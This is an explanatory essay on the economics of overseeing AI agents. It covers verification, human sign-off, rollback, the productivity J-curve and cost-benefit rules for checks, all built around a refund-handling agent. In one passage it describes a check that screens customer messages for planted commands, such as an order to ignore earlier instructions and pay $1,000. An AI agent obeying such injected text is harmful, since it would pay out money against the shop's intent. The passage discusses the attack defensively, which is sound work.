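# Oversight of AI Agents as an Investment: Verification, Recovery and Human Sign-off, and When Firms Cut Them

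## What oversight of AI agents consists of, and why its cost is disputed

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with limited instruction along the way. Unlike a chatbot that answers questions, an agent can look up an order, pay a refund, edit a program or send an email. Because agents act on real accounts and files, the firms that deploy them also pay for oversight. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, defines oversight as the work of supervising agents so that people can recognise and address their failures. Oversight scaffolding is all the software and staff time a firm uses to catch, limit or approve what an agent does.

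People who build, sell and study agents disagree about how long firms will have to pay for oversight. Adopting electricity and computers also required heavy spending on things other than the machines, and much of that spending ended once firms had reorganized their work. Oversight may follow the same course, or it may resemble bookkeeping, which a firm pays for as long as it is in business.

### One refund, from request to reversal

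A hypothetical online shop sells kitchen equipment and uses an agent to handle refund requests. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, which recommends agents for work that involves judgement and exceptions, also uses refund approval as an example. A customer writes that one of two coffee grinders, bought for $320 each, arrived cracked. The agent finds the order, checks the shop's refund policy and correctly concludes that the shop owes a refund. But it enters $640, the total for the whole order, instead of $320.

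No money has moved yet. The agent can pay only by calling a tool, here a program that sends instructions to the shop's payment processor. OpenAI advises firms to rate each tool's risk by whether it only reads data or also changes it, whether its effects are reversible, which permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A refund tool is risky by most of these measures, so the shop has put a verification layer in front of it. This is an automated check on an agent's output or actions, such as a test suite, a monitor or a second model acting as reviewer. One of the shop's checks screens the customer's message for planted commands, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions and pay out $1,000. Another compares the proposed refund with what the customer paid. Both are $640, so the refund passes.

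The shop also requires human sign-off on refunds above $200. Human sign-off means that an agent's action or output cannot take effect until a person approves it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains how this works in the company's software kit for developers. When the agent calls a tool that needs approval, the program records an interruption instead of executing the call, and returns a saved state of the run. Once someone approves or rejects the call, the same run resumes from where it stopped, even if that is hours later. At the shop, an employee sees a photograph of a cracked grinder and an amount that matches the order. The employee approves the refund after three minutes, and the error has now passed two checks.

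A recovery mechanism is a way to stop an agent or undo what it did, such as a backup, a rollback or a halt switch. The shop uses a delay, holding approved refunds until midnight. At 11 p.m., a clerk matching refunds against damage reports finds a $640 refund for a single grinder, cancels the payment and enters $320. After midnight, the shop would have had to ask the customer for the money back or write it off. However, the delay also makes every customer with an honest claim wait longer.

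An agent that changes software goes through similar stages. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a website where an agent submits each piece of work as a proposed change in a fixed format and cannot publish pages or write to the live database. Software can check the format, but a valid format doesn't show that the change is correct, so a reviewer has to judge it. Recovery is often easier than with payments because version-control software keeps earlier versions of the code, but restoring one can't undo a leak of customer data caused by the faulty code.

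### What makes spending an investment

The comparison with electricity and computers rests on the idea of a general-purpose technology, which firms use across the economy, which keeps improving, and which prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. The electric motor, for example, changed how factories, kitchens and railways worked, and engineers in each of those fields then found further uses for it. Economists often call AI a general-purpose technology. If they are right, the history of the earlier ones gives some guide to what adopters spend and when they can stop.

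Complementary investment is spending on the other things a technology needs before it pays off, such as new procedures or skills. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else gained little. They gained more when they rearranged the whole floor so that each machine had its own motor. A shop that adopts an AI agent likewise has to rewrite its refund policy so that the agent can follow it, connect the order database, and teach staff what the agent's mistakes look like.

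Much of what such spending produces is intangible capital, which means lasting productive assets without physical form, such as software, procedures or know-how. The rewritten policy and the program that compares refunds with orders are both examples. National statistics miss much of this capital, so measured productivity can dip while firms build it and rise sharply when they later use it. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) modelled and named this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve*.

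Corrado, Hulten and Sichel (2006), in *Intangible Capital and Economic Growth*, use a test from the theory of capital to distinguish an investment from an ordinary running cost. Any use of resources that lowers consumption now in order to raise it later is an investment, whether or not the result is a physical object. The United Nations' *Capital account*, a draft chapter of the 2025 international standard for national accounts, has a more practical criterion: a fixed asset is something that producers use repeatedly or continuously for more than a year. Coal is not a fixed asset by this criterion because, although it keeps for a very long time, a producer can burn it only once.

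The three minutes the employee spent on the grinder refund are an operating cost, because the next refund will take another three minutes. The program that compares amounts with orders is an asset, because the shop paid to write it once and runs it on every request. Each run uses some computing, so the verification layer also has an operating cost, but a much smaller one.

Human sign-off starts out partly as an investment and becomes mostly a running expense. Each approval or rejection records one person's verdict on the agent's work. If the reviewers were careful, a firm can use a few thousand of these records to estimate how often the agent goes wrong and on which kinds of request. The United Nations chapter lists data and databases among fixed assets, so early approvals are partly an investment in knowledge about the agent. The ten-thousandth approval of a familiar kind of request adds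 almost nothing to that knowledge.

Assets also lose value, through obsolescence as well as wear. Oversight is a one-time investment only while the agent and its job stay the same. If the shop switches to a new model or changes its refund policy, its records describe an agent it no longer runs, and it has to repeat some of the investment.

A firm's accounts are a poor guide to whether its spending on oversight has lasting value. Under American rules, a firm records eligible costs of developing software for its own use as an asset but records training and ongoing maintenance as immediate expenses, as the accounting firm Crowe explains in *FASB Revises Internal-Use Software Cost Guidance*. A 2025 revision left the treatment of training and maintenance unchanged, according to KPMG's *FASB issues final ASU software cost accounting*. The shop's checking program can thus appear as an asset while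 the training of its reviewers appears as an expense, although both may be useful for years. Corrado and colleagues attribute accountants' reluctance to count intangibles as assets largely to a lack of evidence, since no outside sale verifies the value of an intangible that a firm makes for itself. They argue that spending should be classified by its economic character rather than by how easily it can be measured.

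### Three answers

The dispute is about the running cost of oversight, which an example with invented figures can separate from the cost of building it. Suppose the shop spent $60,000 to build its scaffolding and receives 20,000 refund requests a month. The automated checks cost one cent per request. One request in twenty exceeds $200 and goes to an employee, who spends three minutes on it at a cost of $1.50. If c is the cost of a check and n is the number of actions it covers, the running cost of that check is c × n. This comes to $200 a month for the software and $1,500 for the employees, or 8.5 cents per request altogether. The building cost is 25 cents per request when spread over the first year's requests, and would be 2.5 cents at ten times the volume.

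On one view, oversight is a lasting cost. Passi and Singh write that human oversight "will always be necessary", because failures can arise whenever an agent turns a goal into a plan and a plan into actions. They argue that better agents will fail less often but will still fail, and that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise because people grow complacent. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, also treat the cost of verification as a constraint that persists as automation gets cheaper. If so, spending per action should stay level or rise, and total spending should grow with the number of actions. But the fact that some failures will always occur does not show that a particular check is worth paying for. If the failures are rare and cheap enough, a firm does better to absorb them.

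On the transitional view, oversight is a complementary investment that firms make while they learn to use agents. OpenAI advises human oversight of sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as large refunds, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) includes verification practices and governance among the investments that lag behind software firms' adoption of AI tools. If this view is right, spending per action should start high and fall towards a small amount of upkeep. Total spending should rise during the build-up and fall afterwards, even as agents take on more work. OpenAI's advice only partly supports this view, because in the same guide OpenAI calls automated guardrails critical at every stage and treats only human oversight as temporary. Code review also takes continuing work, even though a firm needs to set up the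 practice only once.

A third position is that the total cost of oversight persists but shifts from people to software. Francis deSouza, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, has described such a shift in cyber defence, from strategies led by people to an "AI-led defense strategy that's overseen by humans", as quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) contains a similar forecast for software firms, which often budget for AI licences before they budget for the capacity to verify what the AI produces. It predicts that firms will probably automate the low-risk checks and save people's attention for the high-risk ones, rather than hire reviewers without limit. Human spending per action then falls steeply, while software spending per action holds steady or grows as firms add monitors and reviewer models. Total spending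 can still rise if the number of actions grows faster than the cost of overseeing each one falls.

The rows below show what the shop's monthly running bill might be under each view once requests have grown tenfold, to 200,000. In the transitional row, the shop has dropped sign-off and runs its automated checks on one request in ten. In the changing-composition row, it spends three cents per request on software and sends only 500 refunds a month to a person.

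| | People | Software | Total | Per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today (20,000 requests) | $1,500 | $200 | $1,700 | 8.5 cents |
| Lasting cost | $15,000 | $2,000 | $17,000 | 8.5 cents |
| Transitional investment | $0 | $200 | $200 | 0.1 cents |
| Changing composition | $750 | $6,000 | $6,750 | 3.4 cents |

A growing oversight budget cannot by itself show whether the cost is lasting or its composition is changing, because total spending rises in both cases. Falling spending per request fits both the transitional view and the changing-composition view. An observer needs total spending, spending per request, and the split between people and software. Public promises to keep a "human in the loop" help very little. Technology leaders often make them, but Axios pointed out in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) that who these humans are and where they fit remains unsettled.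 The phrase can describe an employee who approves every large refund and, by some accounts, one who glances at a dashboard covering a million of them.

Each view is about the oversight agents need, but budgets show only the oversight firms buy. Spending would also fall if firms stopped paying for checks they still needed.

### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose the shop has six quiet months, concludes that it needed sign-off only during the transition, and drops it. It immediately saves $1,500 a month. If sign-off is still needed, five $320 overpayments a month that a reviewer would have caught would exceed the saving, and the shop may not discover them until someone reconciles the year's accounts. By then the employees who knew how to spot a suspicious refund may have moved to other work, so the shop would have to train people again to restore the check.

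The opposite mistake, keeping sign-off too long, is harder to notice. A shop whose sign-off has long since stopped preventing enough losses to justify its cost still spends $18,000 a year on it, and 12,000 customers a year wait for an approval that was never really in doubt. At ten times the volume, sign-off takes 500 hours a month, roughly the working time of three full-time employees. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that in software, review capacity does not expand just because agents can produce more. A firm that insists on approving everything must therefore either keep hiring or limit what its agents produce. Passi and Singh think oversight is permanent, but concede that agents lose much of their practical value if people have to review every action.

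In principle, the shop can avoid both mistakes by comparing what a check costs with the loss it prevents. The cost is on the payroll, but the loss is much harder to see. Sign-off was one of the shop's few ways of seeing it, so a shop that drops sign-off too early also loses some of the evidence that doing so was a mistake.

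## Oversight as intangible investment: the productivity J-curve

Suppose one firm assigns staff to build checks on its AI agents, and another assigns the same number of people to do the checking by hand. At first, both firms report lower output per employee because those people are no longer making things to sell. Their results diverge only when the first firm can send its builders back to production. The productivity J-curve describes that delay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues developed the model to explain why measured productivity tends to be disappointing in the early years of a general-purpose technology. The model also expresses the transitional view of oversight in quantities that an economist could in principle measure.

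### Electric motors and computers

New York and London had electric generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 there was still little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to a History News Network account of *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. David wanted to persuade economists that studying electrification could help them understand computers, which were also slow to show up in productivity figures.

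A steam-powered factory ran a whole production line from one engine, through drive belts that all turned at the same speed. Owners stacked the floors around the engine and arranged the work to suit the belts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the change to motors on individual machines to between 1880 and 1930. Electric drive needed less energy, but Devine gives more weight to the extra output that factories got from the same capital and labour. Productivity growth in American manufacturing picked up sharply only after the First World War, nearly forty years after the first generating stations.

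The idea of a general-purpose technology comes from a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Such a technology keeps improving, which complicates oversight. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast the light bulb with the dynamo, an electric generator. The light bulb raised productivity while workplaces were installing it, then had no further direct effect on growth. The dynamo kept improving and led firms to reorganize repeatedly. They conclude that generative AI resembles the dynamo. If they are right, agents will keep getting more reliable, but firms may have to rebuild some of their checks each time they reorganize.

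In 2002 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang tried to estimate the value of the reorganization that accompanied computers by comparing firms' stock-market values with the computers they owned. Each dollar of computer capital was associated with roughly $12 of market value. Buying $1 of computers can't by itself add $12 of value, because firms would then keep buying until the gap closed. The economists attributed most of the gap to assets firms had built around their computers, such as new processes and trained staff. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about $4, so the data are consistent with anything from about $4 to $20.

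### How the model works

Total factor productivity is output relative to the combined amount of capital and labour that went into it. Economists calculate its growth as a remainder, by taking the growth of output and subtracting what the growth of the inputs can explain:

g(A) = g(Y) − s(K) × g(K) − s(H) × g(H)

Here g is the growth rate of the quantity in brackets. Y is measured output, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, H is hours of labour, and A is total factor productivity. The shares s(K) and s(H) are the fractions of measured output paid to capital and labour. If output grows by 3%, both inputs grow by 2%, and the shares add up to one, productivity grows by 1%.

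The calculation goes wrong when firms also make intangible capital that no statistician counts. Let I be the amount of new intangible capital that firms make in a year and φ its price. True output is then Y + φI. Let U be the stock of intangible capital they have built so far, which is an input just as machines are, and let s(U) be the payment to that stock as a fraction of measured output. Write A* for true productivity and η for φI / (Y + φI), the fraction of true output that consists of unmeasured investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues subtract true productivity growth from measured growth and get:

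g(A) − g(A*) = η × [g(A) − g(I)] + (1 − η) × s(U) × g(U)

The g(I) term arises because the statistics leave out some output. When a technology is new, firms increase their intangible investment quickly, so g(I) is larger than g(A). This makes the term negative and measured productivity growth too low. The g(U) term arises because the statistics also leave out an input, the stock of procedures and software. Once this stock helps produce what firms sell, the extra output looks like a productivity gain, and measured productivity growth is too high.

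Early on, U is tiny and the missing output outweighs the missing input, but later the reverse is true. Plotted over time, the error dips below zero and then climbs above it, roughly in the shape of a J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the algebra alone doesn't guarantee this order, but they expect it because firms have to build intangible capital before they can use it.

The later part of the curve is the harvest phase, when intangible capital already built raises output and firms need less new investment. It is easy to read "less" as "none", and the version of the equation that the paper applies to real data shows why that is a mistake. Statisticians usually can't observe what capital earns, so they assume it earns whatever wages leave over. With that convention, and assuming that intangible capital grows as fast as ordinary capital, true productivity growth is:

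g(A*) = (1 − η) × g(A) + η × [g(I) − g(K)]

In an invented example, unmeasured investment is a tenth of true output, measured productivity grows by 1% a year, and ordinary capital grows by 3%. While intangible investment grows by 8% a year, true productivity growth is 0.9% + 0.5% = 1.4%, so the official figure of 1% is too low. If the growth of intangible investment then slows to 3%, true productivity growth is 0.9%, and the official figure is too high. The statistics now make it look as if firms are collecting the returns on past investment, but firms are still putting a tenth of their true output into intangible capital and spending more on it every year. A J-curve for oversight would therefore not imply that oversight budgets shrink.

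### Two firms with the same dip

A smaller example applies the model to individual firms. Firms A and B each have 100 employees, who each make one unit a year, and both firms start using agents in year 1. Firm A assigns 15 people to build tests, permissions (limits on what an agent can reach) and rollback, which takes two years. In year 3 those 15 return to production, and all 100 employees make 120 units using agents that no longer need watching. Firm B builds none of these safeguards and permanently assigns 15 people to review the agents' work.

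| | A, measured output | A, true output | B, measured and true output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Year 1 | 85 (−15%) | 100 (0%) | 85 (−15%) |
| Year 2 | 85 (0%) | 100 (0%) | 85 (0%) |
| Year 3 | 120 (+41%) | 120 (+20%) | 85 (0%) |

Firm A's true output in the first two years is 100 because what its builders make also counts as output. The example values each builder's work for a year at the one unit that builder would otherwise have made. Firm B's reviewers make nothing that lasts into the next year, so there is no hidden output to add.

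Firm A's output was flat and then rose by 20%, although sales alone would suggest a poor year 1 and an exceptional year 3. If the whole gain comes from the scaffolding, the model treats it as a return on capital, and true total factor productivity has not grown. Firm A gave up 30 units over two years and gets back 20 a year, so it recovers its investment halfway through year 4.

Through the end of year 2, sales and headcount figures do not distinguish firm A from firm B. An outsider would have to look at what the 15 people in each firm were doing, and even that may not be enough to tell the firms apart. Firm A's true output is 100 only if the tests and rollback are worth the 30 units it gave up for them. If the tests miss the errors that matter, firm A has lost those 30 units and its employees will have to keep reviewing.

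On these numbers, Firm B would do better to drop its agents and go back to 100 units. A real firm would accept 15 permanent reviewers only if agents raised the output of the other 85 employees by about 18% or more, and the example leaves out that gain.

### The estimates for computers and research

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the model to the American economy by inferring the value of unrecorded assets from share prices. In data on listed firms from 1962 to 2017, a dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about a dollar of market value, and a dollar of research and development capital with $1.50 to $2.80, depending on the controls. They interpret the excess as intangible assets that accompany research, or as the cost of fitting research into the business.

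They had no comparable firm-level data on computers, so they relied on earlier studies, including the one from 2002, and assumed that each dollar of hardware or software adds $10 of market value, which means $9 of unmeasured assets. On that assumption, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. Software accounts for most of the gap, raising the level by 12.4% by itself, against 3.2% for hardware. The gap depends heavily on the assumed $10 and on investors pricing firms correctly. If the assumed value is lower, the estimates shrink, but the gap for software remains noticeable and still grows.

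The correction does not explain why productivity growth slowed after 2004. Measured growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017, and corrected growth fell further, from 2.20% to 0.71%. Firms were building plenty of hidden capital in the later period, but they had also been building it in the earlier one. A firm whose agents have disappointed should be similarly careful about blaming the J-curve, because investment may explain only some of its poor results.

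The result for research and development is probably the most useful for thinking about oversight. Research comes with large intangible assets, yet correcting for them lowers the level of productivity in 2017 by only 1.6%. Firms have invested in research at a fairly steady rate for decades, so the output that statisticians miss each year nearly cancels the input they miss. The J-curve for research is essentially over, but firms are still spending on it. Oversight could likewise remain a continuing expense after its J-curve ends. The curve can also last a long time. The dip for software began in the 1990s, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that software was still in the building phase in 2017.

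### Has AI reached the harvest phase?

The most detailed evidence on AI comes from factories. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about their use of AI and linked the answers to records of the plants' performance. The plants mostly used AI that predates today's agents, for example machine vision for quality control or software that forecasts sales. Few plants had much of it. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of about 28,500 surveyed plants used any AI as of 2021.

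Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. A second method, meant to separate the effect of AI from the kind of plant that chooses it, produced an estimated loss of about 44%. That estimate applies to plants whose decision depended on whether they had enough AI skills on site, and McElheran and colleagues do not regard it as typical. Early adopters that survived later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021.

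This looks like a different sort of J-curve from the model's, in which true output holds up and only measured output dips. McElheran and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to real disruption. Half-finished goods piled up, and plants bought more robots and shed workers. The researchers also suggest that a plant unsure of its AI might run a parallel backup line to avoid stoppages, which would be a very expensive recovery mechanism. If agents disrupt firms in the same way, firm A's true output in years 1 and 2 would fall below 100, and its investment would take longer to pay off.

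Older plants did worst, and dropping management practices that used to work can explain about half of their productivity loss. The survey covers practices such as regularly reviewing performance indicators and tracing problems to their causes. McElheran and colleagues also describe an earlier study of a car plant where engineers audited quality and workers noted problems on whiteboards, so that managers could fix them for everyone in the same position. Many of these practices are ways of catching mistakes. Some plants seem to have let part of their old oversight lapse while paying for a new system. The statistical calculation doesn't prove that dropping the practices caused the loss, but it fits Kristina McElheran's comments to MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play" and that the friction is worst for established firms.

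The evidence on generative AI is more recent and less systematic. Baily and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. In May 2026, *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* placed software development with AI at the bottom of the J-curve, because firms' verification practices lag behind their use of the tools. This placement is an interpretation rather than a measurement, though software is the industry where firms have used agents most heavily.

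The evidence from later in 2026 is more mixed. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its model Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around it. Firms reorganize in the building phase, as factory owners did when they rearranged their floors around electric motors. Reduced hiring is closer to a harvest. Anthropic was interviewing its own customers, and Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that it chose them for range rather than to represent the economy. The interviews can therefore show that both are happening, but not how common either is.

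Anthropic, which uses agents unusually heavily, shows the same mixture. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts. Individual employees' output also rose over time, which makes it less likely that the company had simply hired better people. Yet human attention had become the bottleneck, and employees were spending time building tools to make the agents' activity visible and monitoring chains of agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work".

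A visibility tool is the kind of spending firm A does, and monitoring is the kind firm B does. So at least one advanced user seems to be collecting returns while still building, much as firms did with software in the 1990s. Most firms are probably still earlier on the curve. None of these sources measures oversight spending separately, and it could be ahead of or behind the rest of what firms are building around AI.

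### Which parts of oversight behave like capital

The Firm A example assumed that scaffolding never loses value once built. Real scaffolding loses value, and some parts do so much faster than others. How closely a part resembles capital depends on whether it lasts, what it costs to use again (the c in c × n), and how much of its value survives when the firm changes its model or gives the agent a different job. The entries below are judgements based on how each part works, since the nearest measurements concern factory management practices rather than checks on agents.

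| Part of oversight | Cost of using it again | After a change of model | After a change of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Almost nothing | Keep most of their value | Need redrawing |
| Rules and tests with a known right answer | A little computing | Keep most of their value, but may miss new kinds of error | Need rewriting |
| Backups and rollback | Storage and upkeep | Keep their value | Fail for new actions that no one can undo |
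| Monitors tuned to one agent's mistakes | Computing on every run | Lose much of their value | Lose much of their value |
| Records of how often the agent errs | Almost nothing | Lose most of their value | Lose most of their value |
| Reviewers' skill | Staff time on every case | Loses some of its value | Loses some or most of its value |
| A single approval | No second use | – | – |

Permissions are the most durable part, because they restrict accounts and tools and don't depend on how the agent reasons. If the refund agent at the online shop can't pay out more than $1,000 in one transaction, that limit holds whichever model the shop uses. A rule is nearly as durable. The shop's program failed to stop the $640 refund because it compared the refund with the whole order. Someone could rewrite it to compare the refund with the price of the damaged item, and it would work on next year's model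 too. The new rule would become obsolete if the shop started offering partial refunds for scratches, because the correct refund would no longer be the full price of the item.

A monitor is more fragile when its builders have tuned it to a particular agent's mistakes. Suppose the shop notices that its agent tends to confuse order totals with item prices, and adjusts a reviewer model to look for that. A new agent may never make this mistake but may make another, such as refunding the same item twice. The monitor still costs money to run, but it catches less. Electric motors were different, because a factory owner who had rearranged the floor in 1925 could later install a better motor without changing the layout again.

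An error rate measured on one agent is a poor guide to its successor's, but the shop can reuse the old requests to test a new model as long as the refund policy stays the same. It can estimate the new model's error rate within hours, paying only for the computing. To do this, it needs a record of the refund it should have paid on each request as well as the approvals, which takes a little more work at the time.

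Some of a reviewer's skill is also useful under any model, such as knowing the refund policy and what a cracked grinder looks like, while knowing where the current agent slips up is specific to that agent. A skilled reviewer can work in only one place at a time, whereas rules, software and data can be used in many places at once, which is why economists call software and data non-rival. McElheran and colleagues found what may be a sign of this: plants that did not use AI themselves but belonged to firms that did had about 40% higher labour productivity. The estimate comes from the same kind of method that produced the 44% loss, and it concerns AI in general rather than checks, but the same reasoning applies. A retailer with ten websites can write one refund rule and run it on all ten, whereas human sign-off for all ten takes ten times the staff.

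The durability of firm A's scaffolding, which took 30 staff-years to build, affects how much the firm can produce. If the scaffolding loses a fixed fraction of its value each year and the firm replaces what is lost, some employees have to stay on upkeep while the rest go on making 1.2 units each.

| Value lost per year | Staff on upkeep | Output per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 120 |
| 10% | 3 | 116.4 |
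| 20% | 6 | 112.8 |
| 50% | 15 | 102 |
| 100% | 30 | 84 |

At 50% a year, firm A permanently has as many people working on oversight as firm B does. What they build is still capital, and firm A still makes 102 units to firm B's 85, but its oversight is no more temporary than firm B's. If the scaffolding has to be replaced completely every year, firm A does slightly worse than firm B and might as well have hired reviewers. So the choice between calling oversight an investment and calling it a lasting cost is partly a false one. It can be both if it wears out quickly enough. (A firm that skipped the upkeep would go on reporting 120 units for a while, and its accounts would look just like a harvest.)

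The firm also partly controls the rate of loss, which depends on what it builds. Suppose permissions, rules and rollback lose 10% of their value a year, while monitors and error records tied to one model lose 80%. If firm A divides its 30 staff-years equally between the two groups, upkeep takes 13.5 people and output is 103.8 units. If it puts 25 staff-years into the first group and 5 into the second, upkeep takes 6.5 people and output is 112.2 units. This assumes that the second mix catches errors as well as the equal split, which is doubtful wherever no fixed rule describes the costly mistakes.

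## When a check is worth its cost

A firm should keep a check only if it prevents more loss than it costs. The loss it prevents depends on the error rate p (the share of the agent's actions that are wrong), the detection rate d (the share of wrong actions that the check catches) and the loss L from a wrong action that takes effect. The cost includes the price of the check, the time people spend waiting for it and the good work it stops by mistake.

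### The rule for one action

Without a check, each action loses the firm p × L on average. With one, the errors that slip through still lose it p × (1 − d) × L. The difference is p × d × L, so the check is worth having when

p × d × L > c + cost of delay + cost of wrongful rejection

Suppose an agent gets 2% of its actions wrong, a check catches 70% of those errors, and each error that gets through costs $500. The check then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.70 × $500 = $7.00 per action. Running it costs $3 per action, and the delay costs $0.50. Wrongful rejections add about $0.20 if the check stops one good action in a hundred and each takes $20 to sort out. The firm pays $3.70 per action to avoid $7.00 in losses, so it should keep the check.

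If a better model then lowers the error rate p to 0.5%, the check's benefit falls to $1.75, less than its $3.70 cost, and the firm should drop it even though it works as well as before. The break-even error rate is $3.70 / (0.70 × $500), or about 1.06%. But firms tend to give a more reliable agent bigger jobs. If longer tasks raise the loss L to $5,000, the benefit rises to $17.50 and the firm should restore the check, even though the agent is no less reliable. The break-even error rate is then about 0.11%.

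A check that would be worth having alone may not be worth adding to another, because it can prevent only the losses that the existing check leaves. In the first example, the check leaves errors in 0.6% of actions, which still lose the firm an average of $3.00 per action. A second check that also cost $3.70 would cost more than it saved, even if it caught every remaining error.

L is harder to estimate than the other quantities. It is an average, so it is $500 whether every error costs $500 or one error in a hundred costs $50,000 and the rest cost nothing. A firm that could not survive a $50,000 loss should check more than the rule suggests. If a firm bears only a share b of the loss, it will be tempted to check less, because it will use b × L in place of L.

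### Inspecting everything or nothing

The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a similar rule for parts arriving at a factory. According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), the firm divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. It should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above that ratio, and none if the share is below it. This is the same as the rule above when a check catches every error, causes no delay and never rejects good work, since p × L > c is equivalent to p > c / L.

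One of Deming's examples is a television maker that paid $0.30 to test each circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one. The break-even rate was 1%, but only 0.015% of the circuits were defective, so testing them all wasted almost 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 circuits. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25 or correct a mistake later for $500. The break-even rate was one error in two thousand transactions, and the actual rate was one in a thousand, so the store should have checked every transaction. Much of the office work agents do is probably closer to the department store's, because checking it costs far less than correcting a mistake later.

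The rule is to check every item or none, because checking has the same expected value for each item. The argument also assumes that the firm tests the final product and that a bad part always makes it fail, so the firm soon finds any missed defect inside the factory. Refunds are different because an overpayment may never be discovered.

Deming's rule also applies only when the error rate is stable. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, described a process as in statistical control when its results vary only at random around a steady level, which makes it possible to predict tomorrow's output from today's. He thought a factory reaches this state only after someone finds and removes the causes of unusual variation one at a time. He also complained that managers thought of quality control as something to "install, like a new Dean, or a new carpet", when it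 required continued learning, year after year.

That learning was meant to make full inspection unnecessary, but in some factories it never did. Emmanuel Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems and inspection technology, applied Deming's criterion to several manufacturing cases and found that it matched what the factories did. In several of them, long efforts to improve the process did not make it good enough, so full inspection remained necessary indefinitely under that criterion.

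Deming was wary of calculations like these. He thought no one could put a dollar value on an unhappy customer, and he suspected that Japanese manufacturers would have rejected statistical control in 1949 if they had relied on cost-benefit analysis. He also knew of a company that lowered its recorded defects by getting rid of eight of its ten inspectors, until customers started returning the defective goods. A firm that estimates p from the errors its reviewers report could make the same mistake.

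### When sampling beats both extremes

Checking some of the work makes sense when the error rate sometimes jumps and a few checks can reveal the jump. Suppose an agent performs 1,000 actions a day and usually gets 0.5% of them wrong. On one day in twenty, a change such as a new format for a supplier's invoices raises the error rate to 10%. The average is just under 1%, which is below the break-even rate of 1.06%, so a firm that looked only at the average would check nothing.

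Alternatively, the firm could check the first 50 actions each day and check the rest only if it finds at least two errors. The daily costs below include both the checks and the errors that get through, still at $3.70 per check and $500 per error.

| | Ordinary day | Bad day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $2,500 | $50,000 | $4,875 |
| Check everything | $4,450 | $18,700 | $5,163 |
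| Check 50, then decide | $2,622 | $22,461 | $3,614 |

Sampling is the better choice by a wide margin, even though it misses about one bad day in eight. It would lose most of this advantage if bad spells lasted only a few minutes, because they would end before the sample revealed them. It would also be a poor choice where one uncaught error could ruin the firm.

Even when Deming's rule favours no inspection, SPC for Excel advises inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is still in control. For an agent, the equivalent is to keep checking a small sample of its work after the firm has stopped checking everything, because an update to the model or a new kind of customer can change the error rate p without warning.

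### Checks that depend on a report

Economists arrived at selective checking by studying a different problem, in which one party knows the truth and has a reason to lie. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered two parties who want to share a risk. One has an uncertain income, for example from a business project, and the other can learn that income only if someone pays for an audit.

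If the payment varied with unaudited reports, the borrower would always report whichever income led to the smallest payment. The payment therefore has to be fixed whenever there is no audit, and an audit is needed only when the borrower asks to pay less. Townsend showed that, under certain assumptions, the best contract of this kind requires audits only when income falls below a threshold. This is much like ordinary debt, where a firm pays its lenders a fixed sum and has to open its books only if it defaults. Insurance with a deductible works similarly, because nobody pays to verify losses too small to claim.

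Townsend then showed that random audits can do even better. In his example, a borrower who lies about a good year and gets audited ends up with nothing. This penalty is severe enough that the lender can audit only some reports of a bad year without tempting the borrower to lie, which saves both parties the cost of the other audits. Townsend considered this a major criticism of his own fixed rule, and pointed out that bank examiners and tax authorities already audit partly at random.

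Random audits would deter false claims by the online shop's customers, who know whether a grinder arrived cracked. If the shop asks for proof on a random share of claims and bans anyone it catches lying, it also deters lying on the claims it doesn't check. But the chance of an audit doesn't make an agent read an order more carefully, so it wouldn't prevent a mistake such as typing $640 instead of $320. If the shop checks a random half of the refunds, it catches only about half the errors it would catch by checking them all.

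A firm that relies on the agent to request checks can miss errors, because an agent that has misread an order usually has no indication that it should request one. To check selectively, the firm needs a measure of doubt that is higher for wrong actions than for correct ones.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

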